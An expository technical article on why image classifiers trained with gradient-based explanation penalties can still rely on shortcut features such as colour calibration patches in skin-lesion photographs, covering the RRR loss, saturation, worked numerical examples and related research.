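# Models that pass explanation penalties while still relying on shortcut features

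## The penalty, the shortcut and two ways of measuring reliance

An explanation penalty is a way of training a machine-learning model to ignore parts of its input. A person marks the parts that are irrelevant to the task, and a formula scores how much each part mattered to the model's prediction. Training then reduces the scores on the marked parts along with ordinary prediction errors. Researchers have found that this sometimes stops the model from using the marked parts and sometimes only lowers their scores.

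One example comes from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), which maintains a public archive of skin lesion photographs with diagnoses. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) retrieved 19,298 images of benign lesions and 2,506 of malignant ones for *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models for Skin Cancer Diagnosis*. Coloured patches, which are elliptical charts for colour calibration, appear in 8,973 of the benign images (46 per cent) and in none of the malignant ones. Every lesion photographed with a patch in these images is therefore benign, although the patch has nothing to do with the skin. A network can raise its accuracy by learning to classify any image with a patch as benign.

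Nauta and colleagues trained a standard image network, VGG16, on these data and then edited the test images. When they pasted patches into malignant images, the share that the network recognised as malignant fell from 88.6 to 19.1 per cent. When they painted over the patches in benign images, the network reclassified 21.1 per cent of them as malignant. The network still classified most benign lesions as benign without the patch, but a patch usually outweighed whatever it had learned about malignant tissue. *Quantifying acceptable artefact ranges for dermatologic classification algorithms* reports the same reliance on patches in other networks trained on the archive, and describes cropping the patches out by hand where possible.

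### Shortcut features, masks and attributions

The patch is a shortcut feature, meaning an input feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in the cases the model is meant for. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes shortcuts from spurious correlations. A spurious correlation is a property of the data: the label correlates with a feature irrelevant to the task. A shortcut appears only when a model bases its decisions on that correlation. Some spurious correlations exist in the world (waterbirds tend to be photographed near water), while others come from how people collected the data, as the patches probably do.

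Nothing in ordinary training stops a model from taking the shortcut. The model learns only from images and labels, which don't specify what makes a lesion malignant, and a coloured ellipse is easier to detect than an irregular border. The same survey notes that models also tend to rely on a spurious feature when it is less noisy than the relevant ones.

A mask, which is a person's marking of which parts of an input are irrelevant (or relevant) to the task, supplies some of the missing information. Drawing masks by hand takes a lot of work, so in *Interpretations are Useful* (2019), Rieger, Singh and colleagues used a program to produce them for the ISIC patches. The program cut each image into segments and selected those whose colour differed strongly from typical skin. Nauta and colleagues later reused these masks, found that some left part of the patch uncovered, and enlarged them.

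An attribution is a score for each input feature, meant to measure how much it mattered to a prediction. The scores form a saliency map when they are drawn over an image. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, show such maps for a network that sorts faces into smiling and not smiling. The network was trained on photographs in which a watermark is usually bolder on the smiling faces. The maps put large scores on the watermark, and for some faces hardly any on the mouth, so a person who sees them knows to mask the watermark.

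The simplest attribution method is the input gradient, the rate at which a model's output changes as each input feature changes. For a 28 by 28 greyscale image, it is a list of 784 numbers, one for each pixel. A large positive number means brightening the pixel slightly would raise the output, and a number near zero means a slight change would barely affect the output.

### The 2017 penalty

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, built a training loss on input gradients. It took the name RRR from the title, and later papers also call it Grad-Reg or R3. Let $x_{nd}$ be the value of feature *d* in training example *n*, let $p_{nk}$ be the probability that the model gives to class *k* for that example, and let $c_n$ be its correct class. Write $s_n = \sum_k \log p_{nk}$ for the sum of the log-probabilities of all the classes. The mask is a table $A$ in which $A_{nd}$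 is 1 if feature *d* is irrelevant in example *n*, and 0 if it is not. Training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to minimise

$$
L = \underbrace{-\sum_{n} \log p_{n c_n}}_{\text{label loss}} \;+\; \underbrace{\lambda_1 \sum_{n,d}\Bigl(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial s_n}{\partial x_{nd}}\Bigr)^{2}}_{\text{explanation penalty}} \;+\; \underbrace{\lambda_2 \sum_i \theta_i^2}_{\text{weight decay}}
$$

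The label loss is ordinary cross-entropy. For each example, it equals minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct class, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3.

The explanation penalty takes the derivative of the sum $s_n$ with respect to each feature, multiplies it by the feature's mask entry and squares the result. Unmasked features add nothing because their mask entry is zero. A masked pixel with a derivative of 0.2 adds $0.04\lambda_1$ to the loss, and halving the derivative cuts this to a quarter. Ross and colleagues used log-probabilities because they worked best in practice, and summed over classes because this gave slightly more stable results than using the log-probability of the predicted class alone.

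Weight decay has no connection with the mask. It is a standard device that keeps the parameters small, here with $\lambda_2 = 0.0001$.

The usual way to set $\lambda_1$ would be to try several values and keep the one with the best accuracy on validation data, but these data normally contain the same shortcut as the training data and so favour a model that uses it. Ross and colleagues instead raised $\lambda_1$ until the explanation penalty and the label loss were of similar size. In most of their experiments, this value was 1,000. Values ten times larger or smaller made little difference, but with far larger values the penalty outweighed the label loss so heavily that the network guessed at random.

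Two aspects of RRR's design matter for what later researchers found. First, if the mask covers every feature of every example, RRR becomes a general penalty on large gradients. Ross and colleagues cite work from 1992 showing that such a penalty can improve generalisation by itself, so better test accuracy under RRR may be due partly to smoothness as well as to the mask. Second, the marked feature stays in the input. Ross and colleagues preferred this to deleting it because human masks may be imprecise and because replacing part of an input requires deciding what to put there. The loss therefore uses only the derivative at the unaltered image and never compares the model's predictions with and without the patch.

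Ross and colleagues wrote that if explanations faithfully describe how a model behaves, constraining them to match expert knowledge should bring the behaviour closer to that knowledge too. Rieger and colleagues generalised the penalty to allow any differentiable attribution method in place of the gradient, and attached the same condition, "Assuming a truthful explanation method". Ross and colleagues considered input gradients "necessarily faithful to the model" but conceded that they can be zero far from the decision boundary, which is where the predicted class changes. A gradient describes the effect of tiny changes to the input, so it may not show the effect of a large one, such as removing a patch.

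### What the 2017 experiments measured

The best-known test in the paper is Decoy-MNIST, an altered version of the MNIST collection of handwritten digits. Ross and colleagues placed a 4 by 4 grey square in a randomly chosen corner of each image. In the training images, the shade of the square is 255 − 25*y*, where *y* is the digit, so a 0 has a white square (255) and a 9 has a dark grey one (30). In the test images, the shade is random. The name now covers several versions of the test. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023), for instance, places the decoy beside the digit and randomly swaps their positions.

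On plain MNIST, a small network with two hidden layers reached 98 per cent accuracy in training and 96 per cent on test images. On Decoy-MNIST, its training accuracy rose to 99.6 per cent and its test accuracy fell to 55 per cent. This was still well above the 10 per cent expected from random guessing, so the network had learned something about the digits as well as the squares. It misclassified a 7 in one test image as a 3 because of the square. Ross and colleagues then trained the network with the penalty, using masks marking the squares in every training image, and test accuracy returned to the plain-MNIST level.

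They also combined two small data sets, one medical and one botanical, into one called Iris-Cancer. Each example had 34 features, including four measurements of iris flowers that served as the shortcut. Without the penalty, average test accuracy was 92 per cent with the iris features present and 81 per cent when they were removed from the test data. With the penalty on the iris features, accuracy was almost the same in both cases.

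In both experiments, the researchers changed the shortcut at test time and measured accuracy, so the evidence is about behaviour. Their third example used tiny colour images in which two rules always held together, one about the corner pixels and one about the top row. The network consistently learned the corner rule. With a penalty on the corners, the large gradients moved to the top row, and Ross and colleagues concluded that the network had switched rules. Accuracy could not confirm the switch because both rules gave the right answer on every image. The evidence for it was the location of the gradients, the same quantity that the penalty had acted on.

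Ross (2018) repeats these experiments in the thesis *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* and concludes that gradient regularisation "actually changes why our model makes predictions". The conclusion is sound for Decoy-MNIST and Iris-Cancer, but both are easy settings, with a small network, a shortcut planted by the researchers and an exact mask for every training example. The results show that the penalty can remove reliance on a shortcut, but not how often it does.

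### Attribution and reliance

Two quantities are in play, and it helps to write them down. Let *f*(*x*) be the probability that the model gives to some class for input *x*, let *M* be the marked region, and let *x*′ be the same input with the marked region changed, for example with the patch painted over. Then

$$
\text{attribution on } M = \sum_{d \in M}\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_d}\right|, \qquad \text{reliance on } M = \left|f(x) - f(x')\right|,
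$$

each averaged over many inputs. Other attribution methods can take the place of the gradient in the left-hand formula. The right-hand formula needs no attribution method at all, only two runs of the model, and an experiment of this kind is an ablation test. Its result depends partly on what fills the gap. Nauta and colleagues used this measure: pasting in a patch moved the predicted probability for malignant images by 0.46 on average, and painting one out moved it by 0.27 for benign images.

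Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) define a related score in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They start with images that lack the shortcut and that the model assigns to a class other than the shortcut's. They then add the shortcut and measure how often the prediction changes to the shortcut's class. They treat a model as dependent on the shortcut if the score is above 0.85, and as free of it if the score is below 0.1.

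Since attribution and reliance can each be high or low, there are four combinations.

| | High reliance | Low reliance |
|---|---|---|
| **High attribution** | The map correctly exposes the shortcut | False alarm |
| **Low attribution** | The map looks clean, but the model still uses the shortcut | The result that the penalty is meant to produce |

The unpenalised network on Decoy-MNIST had high attribution and high reliance. Its gradients were large on the grey square, and its accuracy collapsed when the square's shade was randomised. With the penalty, the network's accuracy recovered, which shows that its reliance had fallen to a fairly low level.

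Saliency maps often highlight features that a model does not rely on. Adebayo and colleagues took models that, by the team's own score, did not rely on a hospital tag or similar label, and gave them images with one pasted on. They compared the resulting saliency maps with an ideal map that marks only the tag, using a similarity index on which two unrelated images score close to zero. Across four attribution methods and three tasks, the similarity ranged from 0.41 to 0.81, so a person looking at those maps would suspect a dependence that was not there. High attribution on the marked region therefore does not prove that there is anything for a penalty to correct.

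A model that passes the explanation penalty while still relying on the shortcut combines low attribution with high reliance. This combination can arise even without a penalty. Adebayo and colleagues trained models to depend on a blurred background, and none of the attribution methods they tried reliably revealed the dependence, even when the researchers knew what to look for. A penalty adds to the concern because it makes low attribution a goal of training. The optimiser can lower attribution by making the model ignore the patch, or by any other parameter change that flattens the gradient there, and the penalty is equally small in both cases.

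Plausibility is the agreement between an attribution map and a human mask, while fidelity is the agreement between the map and what changes the model's predictions. If a skin-cancer network depends on patches, a faithful map highlights the patch and is therefore implausible. A map that highlights only the lesion is plausible but unfaithful. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) measure plausibility, fidelity and changes in the model's behaviour separately, and argue that success on one cannot substitute for success on another.

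### Shifted test sets and worst-group accuracy

Many papers report accuracy rather than reliance, but ordinary accuracy can be misleading about reliance. Delzer and Bender explain that test data usually come from the same source as the training data and contain the same correlation between shortcut and label, so a model that uses the shortcut scores well. In a shifted test set, the shortcut no longer correlates with the label as it did in training. Dembinsky and colleagues compare accuracy on two test sets, one that keeps the training correlation and one that assigns the shortcut at random.

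Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the group of examples where it does worst. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) forms one group for each combination of label and shortcut feature value.

An invented example shows how the measures differ. Half of 1,000 lesion images are benign, and a patch appears in 90 per cent of the benign images and 10 per cent of the malignant ones. One model relies on the patch and is right 98 per cent of the time when the patch or its absence points to the correct label, but 40 per cent of the time when it points to the wrong one. Another model ignores the patch and is right 90 per cent of the time in both cases.

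| Group | Ordinary test set | Shifted test set | Patch-reliant model | Patch-blind model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, patch | 450 images | 250 images | 98% | 90% |
| Benign, no patch | 50 images | 250 images | 40% | 90% |
| Malignant, patch | 50 images | 250 images | 40% | 90% |
| Malignant, no patch | 450 images | 250 images | 98% | 90% |

On the ordinary test set, the patch-reliant model gets 92.2 per cent of the images right and the patch-blind model 90 per cent, so choosing by average accuracy would favour the model with the shortcut. On the shifted set, the patch-reliant model gets 69 per cent right and the patch-blind model still gets 90 per cent. Worst-group accuracy does not depend on how many images each group contains, so on both sets it is 40 per cent for the patch-reliant model and 90 per cent for the patch-blind model. A penalty that works may well lower accuracy on the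 ordinary test set, so a small loss there should not count against it.

Gaps of about this size occur in practice. Sagawa and colleagues built the Waterbirds data set by placing photographs of birds on land or water backgrounds, with most waterbirds on water and most landbirds on land. A network trained in the standard way had an average test accuracy of 97.3 per cent and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0 per cent. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, had 56 of the 4,795 training images. Accuracy on the training images was nearly perfect in every group, so the network had fitted the exceptions without learning a rule that worked on new ones.

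Small groups also make the measurement noisy. With 50 images and an accuracy near 40 per cent, the standard error is about seven percentage points. Delzer and Bender found that having few such images in validation data made tuning correction methods unreliable.

No malignant image in the ISIC archive has a patch, so one of the four groups is missing. Rieger and colleagues therefore reported results on the test images without patches as well as on the full test set. Nauta and colleagues' results for their own network show how much a patch-free test can miss. Leaving out the images with patches lowered the share of benign lesions correctly identified from 75.0 to 53.7 per cent. Part of that fall probably reflects easier lesions in the images with patches, because 78.8 per cent of those were still correctly identified after the patches had been painted out. The share of malignant lesions correctly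 identified stayed at 90.2 per cent because the malignant images were the same. That share fell to 19.1 per cent on malignant images with patches, which the researchers had to create themselves.

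## Why gradients can be small on a feature the model uses

If the coloured patch on a lesion photograph is faded out in small steps, the input gradient at the original photograph gives the effect of the first step. The model's reliance on the patch is the total effect of all the steps. The gradient can therefore be small even when the model uses the patch, because the model's output can change very little at the first step and a great deal at a later one.

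### The gradient along the path

As in the reliance formula, *x*′ is the image *x* without the patch and *M* is the marked region, but *f* can now be any output of the model. Let α be the strength of the patch in an intermediate image, from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully present). Then

$$
f(x) - f(x') \;=\; \sum_{d \in M} (x_d - x'_d)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_d}\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)\,d\alpha .
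$$

Each marked feature contributes its change in value times the average slope along the path. The other features contribute nothing because they are the same in both images.

In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) turned this formula into an attribution method called integrated gradients. Each feature's score is its term in the sum, so the scores add up to the difference between the two outputs. This property, called completeness, follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus and holds for any continuous function that is differentiable almost everywhere, which includes standard neural networks.

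RRR uses only the derivatives at the training images, where α is 1. The label loss does not constrain the slopes at the intermediate images either, because half-faded patches do not occur in the training data.

In a linear model, the slope is the same everywhere, so a feature with zero gradient at one training image has no effect on the output. A feature can have zero gradient at an image and still affect the output only if the slope varies. Sundararajan and colleagues give a simple example, the function 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*), where ReLU(*z*) is *z* if *z* is positive and 0 otherwise. The output rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. The gradient at *x* = 2 is therefore zero, even though the output is higher there than at *x* = 0. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) calls this flattening around the input "saturation", which is the usual term.

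### A patch with a flat response at both ends

An invented example shows how completely a gradient penalty can miss a shortcut. Let *s* be 1 if a lesion image has a patch and 0 if it does not. A classifier computes a logit *z*, which it converts into the probability of "benign" by the formula *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). The patch adds

$$
5\cdot \mathrm{clip}\bigl(10(s-0.5),\,-1,\,1\bigr)
$$

to the logit, where clip replaces anything below −1 with −1 and anything above 1 with 1. Suppose that the rest of the image adds nothing.

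| Patch strength *s* | Logit | Probability of "benign" | Slope of the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no patch) | −5 | 0.007 | 0 |
| 0.45 | −2.5 | 0.076 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 50 |
| 0.55 | 2.5 | 0.924 | 50 |
| 1 (patch) | 5 | 0.993 | 0 |

Every real image has *s* = 0 or *s* = 1, and the slope is zero at both, so the explanation penalty is zero whether it uses the gradient of the logit, the probability or RRR's sum of log-probabilities. But painting out the patch lowers the probability from 0.993 to 0.007. The logit changes only between *s* = 0.4 and *s* = 0.6, where a slope of 50 over a distance of 0.2 produces the full difference of 10. Integrated gradients on the probability, computed from *s* = 0 to *s* = 1, would give the patch a score of 0.987, the full change in probability.

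If every benign training image has a patch and no malignant one does, this model's label loss is about 0.007 per image, compared with 0.69 for a model that always outputs 0.5.

A network with two hidden units can represent the function exactly, as −5 + 50·ReLU(*s* − 0.4) − 50·ReLU(*s* − 0.6). Its four connection weights can each have a magnitude of about 7.1. Their squares add up to 200, so RRR's usual weight decay of 0.0001 adds only 0.02 to the loss. A wider ramp would need smaller weights and would still be flat at 0 and 1, provided it started above 0 and ended below 1. Mild weight decay therefore favours a gentler ramp of nearly the same height, which leaves the model's reliance on *s* almost unchanged.

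Such a model can avoid the penalty even more easily on the skin-lesion data. The masks mark patches, so the penalty does not apply to images without a patch. The model's response therefore has to be flat only where the patch is present, as in Sundararajan and colleagues' function.

Using the shortcut while keeping gradients small is harder on Decoy-MNIST. Its grey square takes ten separate shades, and the masks cover it in every training image. A network that used the shade and still had zero gradients would need a staircase response, flat at each of the ten shades with a step between each neighbouring pair. If the shades varied continuously, there would be no gaps for the steps. The difficulty of learning a staircase response may partly explain why the penalty worked on this dataset.

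### More masks and smoother functions

Marking more training images does not close the gap. Pukdee, Sam and colleagues (2023), in *Learning with Explanation Constraints*, study models that satisfy a constraint on their explanations at *k* randomly drawn examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, such a model's average violation on new examples is at most

$$
2R_k + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2k}},
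$$

where $R_k$ (the Rademacher complexity) measures how flexible the class of models is, as seen through the constraint. For 1,000 marked examples and 95 per cent confidence, the second term is about 0.05.

The guarantee covers new examples from the same distribution, which in the skin-lesion archive would be more benign images with patches. That distribution doesn't include malignant images with patches or images with half-faded patches, so a model can satisfy the constraint on any number of new photographs and still change its answer when someone pastes in a patch. Pukdee and colleagues also cite a result by Bilodeau and colleagues that, without further assumptions about the data or the learning algorithm, common attribution methods do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model would behave on changed inputs.

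One assumption that does help is smoothness. Let *L* be the distance between the two images, measured as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes, and let *H* be the fastest rate at which the slope changes along the path. If the slope is zero at both ends, it can reach at most *HL*/2 in the middle, so

$$
|f(x)-f(x')| \le \tfrac{1}{4}HL^2 .
$$

If it is zero at only one end, the limit is twice as large.

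In the example with the single number *s*, the distance is 1, and a change of 10 in the logit requires an *H* of at least 40. In an image the distance is usually much greater. If a patch covers 1,000 pixels with three colour values each, and painting it out changes every value by 0.5, then *L*² is 750 and an *H* of 0.053 is enough for the same change. A function can therefore look very smooth from one pixel to the next and still respond strongly to a large patch.

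### Which output the penalty differentiates

Saturation can also come from converting logits into probabilities. In a second example, *s* is +1 with a patch and −1 without one, and the logit is *k*·*s*. The logit has the same slope *k* everywhere, so the logit itself does not saturate. But the slope of the probability *p* is *k*·*p*(1 − *p*), and the factor *p*(1 − *p*) shrinks towards zero as the model becomes confident.

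The table compares three possible penalties on the patch. Reliance is the change in probability when *s* switches from one value to the other.

| *k* | Reliance | Squared gradient of probability | Squared gradient of predicted class's log-probability | RRR: squared gradient of summed log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.245 | 0.014 | 0.036 | 0.015 |
| 1 | 0.462 | 0.039 | 0.072 | 0.21 |
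| 2 | 0.762 | 0.044 | 0.057 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 0.987 | 0.0011 | 0.0011 | 24 |
| 10 | 0.9999 | 0.0000002 | 0.0000002 | 100 |

The penalty on the probability rises until *k* is about 1.5 and then falls. At *k* = 10, the model depends on the patch almost completely, but the penalty is about 1/200,000 of its value at *k* = 1. The label loss also falls as *k* grows, so beyond the peak both parts of the loss decrease as the model relies more on the patch. The probability-based attribution formula defined earlier has the same weakness.

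Taking the logarithm of the predicted class's probability doesn't help, because its slope, *k*(1 − *p*) when *s* = 1, also approaches zero for confident predictions. RRR avoids this problem because its sum includes the class that the model rejects. As *k* grows, that class's log-probability falls linearly, and its slope stays close to *k* in size. Ross and colleagues illustrated part of this on two-dimensional data, where gradients of probabilities were sharpest near the decision boundary and gradients of log-probabilities were more even within each region. The choice between summing over classes and using only the predicted class may have mattered little in their experiments, where both versions gave comparable results.

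RRR has a blind spot of its own. For *K* classes with logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$, the derivative that it squares is

$$
\frac{\partial}{\partial x_d}\sum_{j}\log p_j \;=\; \sum_{j}\,(1-K p_j)\,\frac{\partial z_j}{\partial x_d}.
$$

When all the classes are equally likely, every $p_j$ is 1/*K* and the derivative that RRR penalizes is zero, however steep the logits are. For example, if a lesion's tissue contributes −10 to the logit and its patch contributes +10, the probability is 0.5 and RRR adds no penalty for this image, although switching *s* to −1 would bring the probability close to zero. A penalty on the gradient of the probability would be large here, since *p*(1 − *p*) is at its maximum.

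With three or more classes, a tie between just two of them can make the gradient on a feature small. If the feature raises one of the tied logits and lowers the other by the same amount, the two terms cancel in the gradient.

The label loss usually moves training examples away from ties, because an even split between two classes gives a loss of 0.69 and a confident correct answer gives a loss of almost zero. Ties are therefore a smaller problem for RRR than confidence is for a penalty on probabilities, at least once the model fits its training data. The flat ramp is a more serious problem because it gives a zero gradient for every choice of output, and a model can have one and still fit the data very well.

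### Zero gradients in a Gaussian process

In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues analyse how much smoothness a model needs before zero gradients at the training points remove reliance. Their Theorem 1 uses a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which a kernel sets how strongly the values at two inputs are correlated. With two input features, of which the second is the shortcut, the kernel is

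$$
k(x,\tilde x)=\exp\left(-\frac{(x_1-\tilde x_1)^2}{2\theta_1^2}-\frac{(x_2-\tilde x_2)^2}{2\theta_2^2}\right).
$$

The length scales $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ set how far one must move along each feature before the function's value can change much. Long length scales give smooth functions. The theorem treats them as unknown and gives each $\theta_i^{-2}$ a Gamma distribution with parameters α and β, whose mean is α/β. (This α has no connection with the patch strength above.)

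Along with the labels, the model is given a slope of exactly zero along the shortcut feature at each training point. Gaussian processes can treat these slopes as observations because differentiation is a linear operation. This condition is stricter than RRR's penalty, which only discourages large slopes.

The theorem then gives a lower bound on the change in the output when the shortcut moves by an amount δ:

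$$
f(x_1, x_2+\delta)-f(x_1,x_2)\;\ge\;\frac{2\delta\alpha}{\beta}\,\Theta\bigl(x_1^2x_2^6+\delta x_1^2x_2^5\bigr),
$$

where Θ stands for a quantity that grows at the rate shown. According to Heo and colleagues, the way to make the change small is to make α/β small, which means long length scales and a strongly smoothed function. One could in principle smooth only along the shortcut feature, but they point out that a neural network has no separate parameter for the length scale of each input, so in practice one smooths the whole function.

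The proof in the appendix supports a weaker claim than the inequality states. It assumes that δ is far smaller than the distance between the shortcut's starting value and its value at any training point. The result therefore covers only small moves far from the data, not a swap from one training value to another. The proof also averages over the length scales while treating the product of the inverse kernel matrix and the observations as constant, although this product depends on the length scales.

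Several steps also multiply an inequality by numbers that may be negative, which would reverse it. Reversing the sign of every label reverses the sign of the predicted function, so the positive lower bound in the result can't hold for both versions. The safest reading is that the remaining change scales with α/β.

A case small enough to solve exactly supports that reading. Suppose that there are two training points, (−1, −1) with label −1 and (1, 1) with label 1, and that both features have the same length scale ℓ. The first feature is the relevant one. The predicted function fits both labels and has zero slope along the shortcut at both points. At (−1, 1), where the shortcut has switched and the relevant feature has not, a function that ignored the shortcut would still give −1. With *u* = 1/ℓ², the actual prediction is

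$$
f(-1,1) = -\,\frac{4u\,e^{-6u}}{1-e^{-8u}-4u\,e^{-4u}} .
$$

| Length scale ℓ | Prediction at (−1, 1) | Change caused by switching the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.011 | 0.989 |
| 2 | −0.449 | 0.551 |
| 5 | −0.915 | 0.085 |
| 10 | −0.980 | 0.020 |

All four functions fit the training labels perfectly and would have an explanation penalty of zero, but their reliance on the shortcut differs by a factor of about 50. For long length scales, the change is close to 2/ℓ². This agrees with the scaling in the theorem because α/β is the average of 1/ℓ².

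Smoothing alone does not reduce the model's reliance on the shortcut here. Without the zero-slope observations, the two features are interchangeable and the prediction at (−1, 1) is 0 at every length scale, so switching the shortcut always changes the output by 1. The zero-slope constraint specifies which feature the model should ignore, and smoothness extends its effect beyond the training points.

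### The same effect in neural networks

Heo and colleagues also trained a three-layer network on two-dimensional points, with the shortcut on the vertical axis. A classifier that ignored the shortcut would have vertical decision boundaries. When they applied the gradient penalty without weight decay, the boundary was nearly vertical beside each training point but curved in between, so moving straight up from some points changed the predicted class. Adding weight decay with a strength of 1 removed the curvature.

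This illustrated example confirms that gradient descent can produce a function that satisfies the penalty locally and still depends on the shortcut. The hidden dependence here was a bend in the boundary, far milder than the ramp described above. The problem was also an easy one, so the example doesn't show how much smoothing a large image network would need.

An appendix to the paper extends the analysis to networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. Each unit is on or off for a given input. If the gradient on the shortcut is zero at a training image, the contributions of the units that are on cancel. When the shortcut changes, some units switch on and others switch off, so the contributions may no longer cancel. In the two-unit network for the ramp, for example, both units are off at *s* = 0, one is on at *s* = 0.5, and both are on at *s* = 1 with opposite slopes.

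The appendix states that the resulting change grows with the size of the shift and the sum of the squared weights, but its last step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which gives only an upper limit. Small weights therefore limit hidden reliance, which may not exist even when the weights are large.

A gradient penalty can cause some of the smoothing itself. Heo and colleagues observed that it tends to shrink gradients everywhere, because lowering all of them also lowers those on the marked features. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026) proves a related result for kernel ridge regression, a method that fits smooth functions to data, with a penalty on the gradient over the whole input. As the penalty gets stronger, the model's effective degrees of freedom (roughly, the number of independent patterns it can fit) strictly decrease, and its training error strictly increases. In linear regression,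 such a penalty is equivalent to stronger ordinary weight decay.

A network may need to respond sharply to the relevant features, and smoothing can prevent this. An irregular lesion border, for example, is a fine detail, and a model whose output changes only slowly with its input may miss it. A practitioner who increases the smoothing until the shortcut disappears may therefore also lose accuracy on the task, which Heo and colleagues see as the main drawback of gradient penalties.

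### Adding one function to every logit

Even without flat regions, some attribution methods can give a low score because they use logit gradients, which can change without changing the predictions. A classifier with several classes usually computes one logit for each and converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, $p_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. Adding the same amount to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same number, so the probabilities stay the same. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that the added amount can vary with the input. If it is a function *g*(*x*), each logit's gradient changes by the gradient of *g*, while every prediction and the label loss stay the same.

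Suppose the benign logit is 10*s* and the malignant logit is 0. Subtracting 10*s* from both makes the benign logit 0 and the malignant logit −10*s*. The difference is still 10*s*, so the classifier depends on the patch as much as before. But the squared gradient of the benign logit drops from 100 to 0 at every point along the path, so integrated gradients for that logit are also zero.

Whether a penalty has this weakness depends on what it differentiates:

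- A penalty on the logit of a single class is exposed, and so is one on the sum of the logits.
- RRR is not exposed, because it uses log-probabilities. The same goes for penalties on probabilities or on the difference between two logits.
- A penalty on every class's logit separately is only partly exposed. In the example, the best choice of *g* makes the two slopes 5 and −5, which lowers the summed squares from 100 to 50 but no further.
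- A two-class model with just one logit is not exposed, because its probability determines that logit.

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, demonstrated the effect on Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to weight an image network's internal feature maps. They added the same term to all the logits of a VGG19 network trained on everyday photographs. Grad-CAM maps computed from the logits then highlighted the upper left corner, whatever the picture showed. The network's predictions and the maps computed from probabilities did not change.

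They also showed that the label loss has no gradient with respect to the shared term, so further training on labels would not remove it. They suggested that such terms might arise unintentionally. An explanation penalty on a single logit would add to this concern, because it would favor any shared term that cancelled the gradient on the mask, and the label loss would not counteract this.

The shared term does not affect gradients of the loss, but other changes can distort them. Srinivas and Fleuret show that adding a tiny, rapidly oscillating wave to the loss can change its gradient greatly. A sine wave with a height of 0.001 and an angular frequency of 10,000 shifts the loss by at most 0.001, yet it can shift the gradient on a feature by 10. The resulting function is extremely rough, so smoothness limits this distortion just as it limits a hidden ramp.

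Other attribution formulas have different weaknesses. In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) compared two networks for handwritten digits, one with pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other with values from −1 to 0. They adjusted the second network's first layer to compensate, so the two networks had identical predictions and input gradients. Multiplying each gradient by its pixel value, a common variant, still gave different maps because the pixel values differed. A penalty on that product would be zero for a marked pixel with value 0, however strongly the model responded to it. Integrated gradients depended on the choice of reference image, giving matching maps with a black image but not with a reference of all zeros.

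Researchers have also deliberately trained models to produce misleading explanation maps. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) prove in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* that for every classifier there is another that behaves the same on the data but has arbitrarily different maps.

### Whether ordinary training finds such solutions

The proofs and examples so far mostly show that a model can have small gradients on a shortcut feature and still rely on it heavily. They are much weaker evidence of how often gradient descent produces such a model when nobody is trying to mislead. The model with the logit *k*·*s* is simple enough that we can work this out exactly, and the answer depends on both the penalty and the starting point.

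With a penalty of strength 1,000 on the squared probability gradient, the loss has a minimum at *k* = 0.004, where the patch has almost no effect. As *k* grows further, the loss rises to a peak near *k* = 1.5 and then falls towards zero. Training that starts with small weights settles at the minimum. A model that starts at *k* = 10, perhaps because it learned the shortcut before the penalty was added, moves towards even larger values. The second outcome has a far lower loss, but gradient descent that starts with small weights and takes small steps does not cross the peak to reach it.

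RRR at the same strength has only one minimum, at about *k* = 0.08. Training reaches it from either side, and switching the patch then changes the probability by 0.04. So if the logit responds linearly to the patch, RRR nearly removes the reliance wherever training starts. A real network can respond nonlinearly, which makes the ramp a possible solution again. It can also learn the relevant features, which reduces the benefit of using the shortcut.

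Ordinary training may itself favour smoother functions. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) prove that a larger learning rate tends to lead stochastic gradient descent, the standard training procedure, to solutions with lower curvature in the input. Curvature here is the rate at which gradients change, as with *H* above. They assume that training is stable and close to convergence, that the loss is twice differentiable, and that a ratio of signal to sensitivity in the layers does not fall as the learning rate rises.

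A larger learning rate might therefore limit hidden reliance, and it adds little training time. Methods that penalise curvature directly took about four times as long in their comparison. But their analysis is local, and low curvature near the data does not rule out the ramp, which has zero slope and zero curvature at both *s* = 0 and *s* = 1. They also did not study training with masks.

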